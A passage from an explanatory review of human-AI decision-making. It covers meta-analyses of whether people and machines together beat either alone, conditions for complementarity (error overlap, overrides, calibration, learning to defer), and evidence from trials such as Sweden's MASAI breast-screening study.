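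In decision tasks, people chose from a set of options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a summary. The gain of 0.19 on creation tasks was not significantly different from zero, though it was significantly better than the loss on decision tasks. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) said that on many creative tasks the collaborations were "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently", which is more confident than 34 comparisons allow. The researchers suspect that creation tasks suit pairs because these tasks mix work that needs insight with routine work that a machine can do. In most decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

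### Knowing when to trust oneself

Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong ran the experiments with fake hotel reviews and bird photographs, using the same interface and pool of participants for both. The machine was right 73 per cent of the time on each task, and it raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent on the reviews and from 81 to 90 per cent on the birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves. For example, someone who can't recognise a fake review probably can't tell when a verdict on one is mistaken. Their meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis.

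A rough calculation suggests how much better people may have been at choosing between their own answer and the machine's on the birds than on the hotel reviews. It assumes that people's mistakes were unrelated to the machine's and that they always settled on one of the two answers. On the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two answers would then be right in about 48 per cent of cases. To score 69 per cent overall, people would have had to choose the right answer in about 60 per cent of those cases, while always siding with the machine would have been right in 69 per cent of them. On the birds, they would have had to choose the right answer in about 86 per cent of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been right in only 61 per cent.

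Some photographs are hard for everyone, so the real mistakes were probably related and these figures are only approximate. They fit the hypothesis, but also the simpler explanation that bird photographs are easier to check than reviews. A person who doubts the machine's label can look at the photograph again, but a review contains very little that would show whether it is fake.

People can also misuse advice in ways that have little to do with their skill. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people treat a machine's recommendation as separate evidence even though it rests on facts they have already considered. For example, a loan officer worried about an applicant's low income might become more worried on seeing a poor credit score, even if the low income caused the poor score.

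Other people give the machine too little weight. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, a researcher described a fact-checking experiment in which participants didn't respond enough to the AI, mostly because they thought their own information was more accurate than it was. The loan officer needs to rely on the machine less and the fact-checkers need to rely on it more, so telling everyone to trust machines more, or less, would help some people and hurt others.

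### What the average leaves out

The 2024 average comes mostly from older systems. Only 198 of the 370 comparisons used deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, and in another 65 the experimenters simulated an AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about machines advising people than about other ways of working together.

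Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the machine in advance:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback to an AI, which then made the assessment. Together they were 93 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists and 87 per cent for the AI.
- An image-classification program predicted whether it or a person would be more reliable on each image and handed over those where it expected the person to be. This kind of deferral reached 84 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people and 75 per cent for the program.
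- An AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

The first two results are encouraging, but the average gain of 0.22 across all three experiments was not statistically significant. The summaries also show that dividing a task doesn't help if the machine gets the part that people do better.

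Results varied widely, and the researchers estimate that nearly 98 per cent of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error. In 44 per cent of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on a decision task, the person and machine together did better than either alone. Whether the machine explained its answer or stated its confidence made no detectable difference. A re-analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. With so much unexplained variation, an office can't use the average to predict how its own staff and software would do together.

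The augmentation figure may also be too high, because statistical tests suggested that researchers had published comparisons with the person alone more readily when the results favoured the human–AI team. The same tests found no such bias for synergy.

Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected that people supervise machines in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors. The referee was commenting on an early draft, but the objection applies to the published averages too. Suppose a machine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and two of them are disasters, each as bad as 100 ordinary mistakes. If a supervisor prevents both disasters but introduces ten ordinary mistakes, accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 94.2 per cent, while the total harm falls by more than three-quarters. The researchers accepted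 the point and recommended measures that account for how much harm different errors do. However, the averages don't show whether supervisors actually catch the disasters.

### The same pattern with generative AI

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the first well-known field experiment with a modern language model, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 to management consultants. It improved their work on tasks that suited the model, but on a task chosen to lie beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to be right than those who didn't. The experiment was influential because it showed that the same tool could help or harm the same kind of professional. It measured augmentation, since it compared people with and without the model. GPT-4's weaknesses in 2023 are a poor guide to what models get wrong now.

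Synergy also appeared to be improving. In the 2024 meta-analysis, it averaged −0.56 in papers published in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023, though neither of the last two averages differed significantly from zero.

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues reported a new analysis of 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI in many fields, including medicine and education. Almost none of the studies had been in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53, a little below the earlier figure, and synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. People working with generative AI therefore show the same overall pattern as people working with older systems, and the apparent improvement up to 2023 did not turn into synergy.

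AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers and an AI model from a different company each checked a sample of 30 papers at every stage. The checking model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those about full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers call their own checks small, and two AI models can miss the same errors, but errors would have to be large and biased in one direction to reverse the result.

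As machines improve, augmentation should become easier and synergy harder, because a better machine gives people better advice but is also harder for the pair to outperform. The new analysis supports the first prediction, since people gained more from AI when it was better than they were, as it clearly was on decision tasks. The older figures illustrate the second. In 2024 the machine was the stronger partner in 67 per cent of comparisons. If the average gain when people were stronger and the average loss when machines were stronger had stayed the same, raising that share to about 81 per cent would have been enough to lower the synergy figure from −0.23 to −0.35. Better machines could therefore account for the whole drop between the two analyses, even if people had become no worse at using them. The drop is also small enough to be chance.

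In the new analysis, arrangements that divided the labour did better on both measures, and explanations were associated with greater augmentation, although they had made no difference in the earlier analysis. The researchers treat these findings as ideas to test in future experiments, because they tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests.

Of the 451 experiments that compared people with and without generative AI, only 54 also tested the AI alone. The other 397 can show that the AI helped its users, but not whether it would have done at least as well without them.

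### Where the losses come from

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested the AI alone and recorded its conversations with the workers it helped. They gave 650 online workers 12 multiple-choice questions each about mathematics, physics or moral scenarios. The workers answered three questions by themselves and nine with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of their basic pay.

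In mathematics, workers using GPT-4o did significantly better than workers alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Part of the loss arose before workers had to decide whether to trust an answer, because they asked questions in their own words and introduced ambiguity, whereas Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full question when testing it alone. Workers using a weaker model scored no worse than that model alone, apparently because it made more mistakes that they could spot, and spotting them made up for the unclear questions.

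GPT-4o alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama alone on average. When workers used the models, the gap fell to nine points, or to five if the workers had first tried each question themselves. An organisation that pays for a much better model may therefore see only a small part of that improvement in its employees' work. However, online workers with ten cents at stake may try less hard than employees would, and in the 2026 meta-analysis such workers gained less from AI than other participants.

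In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, participants using an AI also scored lower than the AI did alone. They sometimes accepted its wrong advice or overruled its correct advice.

Valerio Capraro and his co-authors isolated the effect of wrong advice, according to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, chosen because their AI model nearly always got them wrong. People working alone were right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for people with access to the AI. In one of the experiments, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions when alone but only 3 per cent when they could consult the AI. The study had not yet been peer reviewed, and it can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use because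 the researchers picked questions to make the AI fail.

People can rely on a machine this uncritically and still do better with it than without it. Their accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong. If its advice raised their accuracy from 27.5 to 90 per cent on questions it got right, access to the AI would improve their average score as long as it was right more than about 23 per cent of the time. This probably helps explain why so many experiments find augmentation, and it means that a gain over people working alone is weak evidence that anyone is checking the machine's answers.

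Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a study by Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman of 3,141 conversations between investors and an AI adviser in early 2024. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates. Each extra message an investor sent was associated with a Sharpe ratio about 2 per cent lower over the following two quarters. In longer conversations, the last portfolio the AI proposed did worse than the first. Investors also tended to buy riskier portfolios than the ones they turned down, without getting better returns.

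The investors chose how much to say, so those who argued with the adviser may have differed in other ways. Comparing the first and last portfolios in a single conversation partly deals with this, because the investor is the same. Half a year is also a short time to judge an investment. Some investors may have wanted more risk, which is a legitimate preference, but people usually accept risk in the hope of a higher return, and these investors didn't get one.

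### Where people still added something

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that people and AI did better together than either alone in a game about managing stock. In each period, players decided how much of a product to order. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. Each of the 69 players played three scenarios, with a different kind of help in each. A standard ordering formula was available in all three.

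| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person, after seeing the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| The language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

Players who saw the model's reasoning and then made their own decision scored on average about 10 per cent higher than players without the model or the model alone, whichever did better. That average could rise without any player beating both, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. The researchers estimated that at least 30 to 60 per cent of players, depending on the scenario, did better than both the model alone and how they themselves would have done without it.

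Some of the gain came from situations like Meehl's broken leg. In one scenario, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as incoming stock. The language model sometimes missed this too, and people noticed and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and, when the product was a blazer, to the seasons.

The experiment is a limited counterexample to the usual pattern, because it covered only three scenarios and the "person alone" already had help from a formula. In the scenario where the language model did especially well by itself, people using it did not clearly outperform the better of person or model alone. When the model decided with occasional guidance from people, it scored slightly lower than it did without guidance. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model could narrow or reverse the advantage of leaving the final decision to a person.

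Evidence on forecasting is thinner. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), cites a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when it had been instructed to be overconfident. This is another example of augmentation, though the study did not establish why it happened. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 people in Berkeley, California, into teams of three and gave 14 of the 26 teams one of four language models. It found that people's abilities predicted how well these mixed teams forecast, while the models' test scores did not. But with only three or four teams per model on average, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between the models.

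## What conditions must hold for a joint decision to be better?

On average, a person and a machine together do worse than the better of the two alone. This is largely a matter of arithmetic, because the pair can beat both members only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which one is right when they disagree.

### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a machine and a person each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The machine is right on 80 and the person on 70. If their errors are independent, the person is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the machine is, so both are right on 56 questions (70 per cent of 80). If their errors overlap more than this, they are both right more often but also both wrong more often.

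| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the machine right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 5 |
| Neither right | 6 | 15 |
| Disagreements | 38 | 20 |
| Pair's highest possible score | 94 | 85 |
| Share of disagreements the pair must settle correctly to equal the machine | 63% | 75% |

Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person in 70, with two possible answers in each case and independent errors. They would disagree in 38 cases. When they agree, the pair normally gives the shared answer, so working together can change the result only in those 38. One of the two must be right in each of them, so a pair that always chose correctly would score 94, including the 56 cases where both are right. The machine alone gets 24 of the 38 right, so the pair must get more than 24 right to beat it.

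If the pair settled its disagreements by tossing a coin, it would get about 19 of them right and make 75 correct decisions in total, more than the person alone but fewer than the machine alone. Any pair that settles between 15 and 23 of the disagreements correctly also falls between the two. This result, called augmentation without synergy, is the usual one in experiments and takes very little skill to achieve.

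Synergy is harder when the person and the machine make the same errors, even if each is as accurate as before. Perhaps they learned from the same textbook cases, or the same blurred scans mislead both. They now disagree on only 20 cases, and the pair has to settle more than 15 of them correctly. In the extreme case, the person is right only where the machine is also right, so the pair can't beat the machine however it handles disagreements.

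People and machines can make different errors because one has information the other lacks. A doctor may know about a recent operation that is missing from the file, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, while a program may have learned from far more scans than the doctor will ever see. They can also make different errors with the same information if they use it differently. Extra information helps the pair only if it corrects some answers and someone can recognise when to rely on it.

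One way to do that is to sort the cases by type. Suppose the errors are independent and 20 of the 100 scans are visibly unusual.

| | 80 routine scans | 20 unusual scans |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 6 |
| Only the machine right | 22 | 2 |
| Only the person right | 4 | 10 |
| Neither right | 4 | 2 |

The machine gets 72 of the routine scans right, compared with 54 for the person, but only 8 of the unusual ones, compared with 16 for the person. A hospital that uses the machine for routine scans and the person for unusual ones would get 88 right, without anyone having to decide which is right when the two disagree.

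A joint decision can be better than either party's own only if each party is better than the other at something. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises a 2022 proof of this by Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi. The proof covers pairs whose error rate on each type of case lies between those of the two members. Such a pair can't beat both members if each member's error rate is constant across types, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every type.

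### Counting overrides

An override is a case in which a person keeps her own answer although the machine disagrees. As with simple formulas, overriding the machine helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of those cases. If the pair always gives the shared answer when both agree, it is therefore more accurate than the machine alone exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

The preprint *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves two conditions for a joint decision to be better. To beat the machine alone, the person's overrides must be right more often than wrong. To beat the person alone, she must switch from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the condition on overrides is enough, because a pair that beats the machine also beats the person.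 These results hold for any yes-or-no task because they follow from counting outcomes. A hospital can use them to decide what to measure, but they don't show how to get more right overrides.

Campagner and his colleagues counted overrides in seven medical studies. In each study, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| What doctors examined | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
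|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Videos of possible gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Videos of small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Videos of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Videos of bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

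Synergy appeared in the three studies where doctors were more accurate than the AI and in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

By the researchers' own counts, however, doctors in the four studies without synergy lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Doctors who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong AI in about 85 to 91 per cent of cases, but those who were wrong at first also kept theirs against a correct AI in 59 to 84 per cent. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have made them more stubborn. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the researchers do not present the comparison as a controlled test.

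The highest possible score in the 100-case example isn't a strict limit, because a doctor can sometimes reach the right answer after both she and the AI were wrong at first. In the study of bowel lesions, this happened in 245 of the 1,371 decisions where both were initially wrong. Consulting the AI may have made the doctors look again. They also abandoned 173 answers that both they and the AI had got right.

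### Confidence and calibration

Often nobody can sort cases by type in advance, so people look at how confident each party is. This helps only if confidence corresponds to accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if an event happens in a proportion p of the cases to which she gives it a probability p. If a calibrated machine gives each of 200 scans a 30 per cent chance of showing a tumour, about 60 of them do.

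Suppose the machine in the 100-case example reports 90 per cent confidence on half the scans and 70 per cent on the other half. If it is calibrated, it makes 5 mistakes in the first half and 15 in the second, so a doctor with limited time should concentrate on the second. A machine that reported 80 per cent confidence in every answer would also be calibrated, but its confidence would not help her find the mistakes. A pair therefore needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

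Even a calibrated machine's confidence can be unreliable in cases where somebody disagrees with it. Suppose the doctor disagrees with the machine on 8 of the 50 scans where it is 90 per cent sure, and these include all 5 of its mistakes. The machine is then right on only 3 of those 8, although it is right on 90 per cent of the 50.

### No free lunch

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed how serious this problem can be. They assumed that two or more parties each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question. A fixed rule then produces an answer from those probabilities alone, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following whoever is most confident. The aim is to get as many answers right as possible.

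They called a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate party, whatever the situation. This standard is far below synergy, but they proved that a rule can meet it only by always following the same party, except when another party is completely certain. Any other rule does worse than all the parties in at least one situation.

Their method of proof gives a small example for the rule of following whoever is more confident. It starts with 32 questions:

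- On 30 of them, the machine gives "yes" a 90 per cent chance, and the answer is yes for 27. On the other 2 it is certain of yes, and right.
- On the 27, the person is certain of yes, and right. She can't tell the remaining 5 apart and gives each a 40 per cent chance of being yes. Two of them are.

Both are calibrated. The machine makes 3 mistakes and the person makes 2. On the machine's 3 mistakes it is 90 per cent sure of yes, while the person is only 60 per cent sure of no, so the rule follows the machine and gets all 3 wrong. If we add another 32 questions in which the person and the machine swap roles, each of them makes 5 mistakes in the 64 questions, while the rule makes 6.

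The theorem covers every conceivable situation, including contrived ones where the more confident party is wrong exactly where the other has doubts, so it does not show that such rules usually fail. In practice, following the more confident party may work well for years. But a hospital can't guarantee that from calibration alone. It also needs independent errors, which it can't assume, or data on how often each party is right when they disagree.

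Peng and colleagues proved this only for fixed rules on yes-or-no questions where every mistake counts equally. Under a squared measure such as the Brier score, the average of the two parties' probabilities never scores worse than the less accurate party.

The exception for certainty suggests letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. This would suit someone who knows about a broken leg. But the guarantee holds only if the person is right every time they are "certain". Being 95 per cent sure is not enough, so the exception is safer for facts that somebody can check than for strong impressions.

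### How much overlap is too much?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in a preprint, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, that if the correlation between a human's errors and an AI's is above a certain limit, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat both. A hospital that has measured this correlation for its doctors and its software could use the limit to check whether synergy is still possible.

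The general idea is plausible, but the formula is a poor guide for most real pairs because it is exact only when both parties are barely better than chance. For a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time and a person who is right 70 per cent of the time, it gives an upper limit of about 1.5 on the correlation. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this limit rules out nothing, even though synergy is impossible if the person is right only in cases where the machine is also right.

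In 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, the pairs below the limit gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member. Those above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero. Guo and colleagues also found larger gains where one party was much better than the other at knowing when it was right. Their results don't apply to discussions in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had at first.

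People who use a new AI model on a new task usually have no record of its errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Byun and Wilder (2026) examined when such people can still be sure of benefiting. Their goal was augmentation, not synergy. In their main model, a scientist and an AI both estimate a number, such as the effect of a planned experiment. The scientist knows how good her own estimates are and how closely the AI's estimates resemble them, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth.

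If she knew that too, any new information in the AI's estimates would help her. Without that knowledge, she can still guarantee an improvement if she can assume that the AI's estimates have at least some minimum connection with the truth and that its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. To do this, she predicts the AI's estimate from her own. If its actual estimate is higher than she predicted, she raises her figure slightly, and if it is lower, she reduces it.

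If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, she can guarantee an improvement only when

γ < δ × v

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. δ is the smallest covariance the expert thinks possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, γ is the largest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and v is the share of the variation in her estimates that comes from error. γ must be less than half of δ if v is one half, and less than a tenth of δ if she is more accurate and v is one tenth. A good expert who wants a guarantee therefore needs her errors to overlap very little with the AI's.

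Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's model GPT-5. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions about 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for forecasts on ForecastBench. They tried to reduce the correlation by changing the model's instructions, such as telling it to reason as a contrarian. Only one of 12 combinations of instructions and task turned a positive correlation negative. Even then, the combined estimate's squared error was about 6 per cent below the best they could get from the human estimates alone.

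The 0.96 figure probably exaggerates how similarly people and GPT-5 think. Forecasters share errors partly because the same events surprise them all. Two people who each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will make identical errors. The human forecasts in these data also had an average squared error of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question. There may therefore be a problem with the data or the scoring.

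### Learning to defer

A hospital with records can use them to find out which cases suit the doctor and which suit the program. An older method, rejection learning, lets a program hand over any case it is unsure about, for a fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed an alternative, learning to defer, because handing over a case makes sense only if the next decision-maker is likely to do better. They imagined a program that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should decide despite its doubts.

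Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a practical way to train such a system:

1. Developers collect past cases. For each one they need the information available to the program, the correct answer and the answer the person gave.
2. They train two functions together: a classifier, which answers cases, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer.
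3. They treat "defer" as an extra answer the program can give. If the person got a past case wrong, the program earns credit only for the correct answer. If the person got it right, the program also earns credit for deferring.
4. When a new case arrives, the rejector estimates how likely each party is to be right. It sends the case to the person if her chance is at least as good as the classifier's.

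The person can have information that the program lacks. The program only has to learn from her past decisions where that information tends to help. She also spends no time on cases that the program decides itself.

Mozannar and Sontag show why training the classifier alone and comparing its confidence with the person's afterwards can fail. In their example, there are two groups of patients, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The classifier can only separate positive from negative cases with a straight line. If developers train it on all the patients, the line is a compromise that fits neither group. If they train it together with the rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each case, the classifier can learn to handle the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the expert.

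The records must meet two demanding conditions. They must include the person's answers to routine cases as well as difficult ones, or the program can't learn where she is weak. The correct answers must also come from somewhere other than the person. In the benefits office, the "fraud" labels largely reflect what staff concluded, so staff would appear to be almost always right and the program would send them too many cases.

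The method also assumes that the person's accuracy stays the same. In the example with routine and unusual scans, the hospital gets 88 right because the doctor is right on 16 of the 20 unusual scans. If a less experienced colleague takes over and gets only 7 of those right, the program still sends the unusual scans to the new doctor, and the total falls to 79, one fewer than the machine would get alone. This continues until somebody notices the change and retrains the program with new records.

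Madras and colleagues suggest training on the decisions of many people, since people tend to share some habits. A rule trained this way would depend less on one doctor but would also fit each doctor less well. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for chest X-rays, so neither study shows how well deferral copes with real staff who change. Later researchers have extended the method to several experts and to whole populations of them, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary.

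### Is beating both parties the right test?

All this work aims at accuracy, usually measured on past cases. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that synergy is too narrow a test of a good partnership. Researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't show a doctor whom to believe about her current patient. It may also disappear when developers update the machine. If the pair scored 84 when the machine alone scored 80, that result is no longer a reason to keep the pair once the machine alone scores 86.

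Synergy also only means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, so their joint result can still be poor. If the person is right 52 per cent of the time, the machine 54 per cent and the two together 56 per cent, they have achieved synergy but are still far too inaccurate to diagnose cancer. An average gain can also hide a loss for a particular group of patients, or take more time than it is worth. If a doctor spends six minutes on each of 100 scans to raise the score from 80 to 82, she works ten hours to prevent two mistakes. That may be well worth her time if the mistakes are missed tumours, but not if they are spelling errors in a report.

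Ferrario and colleagues propose treating synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. A patient or a regulator would also want to know whether the system predicts the right thing, how it performs for different groups, whether staff know its typical faults and who answers for the result. On this view, synergy is not enough for a good partnership. It is not necessary either, because nobody can beat a machine that is always right, yet a person who simply follows one is still part of a reliable process.

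Most of these objections also apply to the accuracy of a machine or a doctor working alone, so they are not reasons to stop measuring synergy. An organisation that claims its staff make a machine's decisions more accurate should still have to show it. The objections matter more when the organisation keeps people involved for other reasons, such as accountability or a patient's right to an explanation. A pair that scores 79 against the machine's 80 might then be a reasonable choice, if the organisation admits it is giving up some accuracy.

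In his single-author preprint, Ferrario considers a stricter test, in which the pair has to beat whichever party does better on each separate case. In the 100-case example with independent errors, the pair would have to get more than 94 cases right, instead of more than 80. A pair that only chooses between the two answers can never pass. A pair that combines numerical estimates can. For example, if the truth is 100 and the two parties say 90 and 110, their average beats both. Ferrario suggests that this standard may suit high-stakes work. The test is useful for seeing how much of its potential a pair leaves unused, but failing it would be a poor reason to reject a pair. A pair that scored 93 would fail, yet a hospital that replaced that pair with the machine alone would make 13 more mistakes in every 100 cases.

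## What has happened in hospitals, courts and public offices?

Hospitals and courts rarely know at the time whether a decision was right. A radiologist may learn only two years later that she missed a cancer, and a judge never learns whether a man he kept in jail would have turned up for his trial. Researchers therefore have to work out which decisions were right as well as whether a machine improved them. They have found large gains in breast screening, mixed results elsewhere in medicine and little sign of improvement in courts.

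### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so Swedish researchers tested whether software could replace most of the second readings. Their trial is called MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Between April 2021 and December 2022 they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI group's readings worked:

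1. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. One radiologist read the examination if the score was 9 or lower. Two read it if the score was 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score throughout, but the program's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the end of the reading.
4. If an examination was among the riskiest 1 per cent, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

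| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |

In the trial, radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers than the comparison group with 44 per cent fewer readings, and they needlessly recalled only seven more women. The trial did not measure how long readings took, but if each takes as long as before, the same staff could screen about 80 per cent more women. Few other tools have raised review capacity that much without an obvious loss of quality.

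The last row of the table gives the trial's main measure, "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. They are often more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if it did not raise the interval-cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval is an increase of 18 per cent, just within the limit.

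The mammography trial doesn't establish that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12 per cent, although The Lancet announced this in a press release, which ecancer reprinted as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The difference was 11 cancers, and if AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time.

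Adding the last row to the cancers found at screening gives 420 women with breast cancer in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about one time in fifty. Radiologists with AI probably found some cancers that would otherwise have been discovered after the two years, and finding cancers early is the purpose of screening. They may also have found some that would never have harmm­ed anyone (overdiagnosis), so that the women were treated needlessly. Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the mildest early cancers, which is reassuring. If AI only found tumours sooner, the next screening round should find fewer in the AI group. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis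 or deaths.

MASAI also can't show synergy, because no group of women had their images read by the program alone. The trial compared one radiologist using the program against two radiologists without it. Swedish hospitals needed that comparison, since nobody was proposing to do without radiologists. All sixteen radiologists worked with the same program and the same make of X-ray machine, and most had years of experience, so a hospital with less experienced staff or different software can't assume it would do as well.

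MASAI used the program mainly to decide where a second radiologist would be most useful. Other researchers have added AI without removing any human readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the ScreenTrustCAD study kept two radiologists, who did not see the AI's results. Any examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the human readings independent but saves no work at the first stage.

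Sánchez reports similar gains in other areas of medicine where doctors have to spot something in an image. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients when software highlighted possible growths during the colonoscopy, and in 40.4 per cent without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer got cancer. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, a program working without a specialist identified 87.2 per cent of those with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it.

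### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better reader

The MASAI result is surprising given the findings of a large experiment on chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists through a Vietnamese hospital group and companies that supply radiologists to hospitals. The radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not have.

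No reliable test exists for many chest conditions, so five experienced chest specialists read every case and their average opinion served as the right answer. The AI matched it better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities were no more accurate on average than those who didn't. They had not ignored it, since their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. They also took 4 per cent longer. The clinical history did help, reducing the average error by 4 per cent. (The specialists had read the histories too, which may have made that information look slightly more useful than it is.)

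The average effect combined gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI's estimate than without it when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, but worse when the estimate was uncertain. Someone who uses information correctly shouldn't do worse after seeing more of it, because she can disregard an uninformative estimate.

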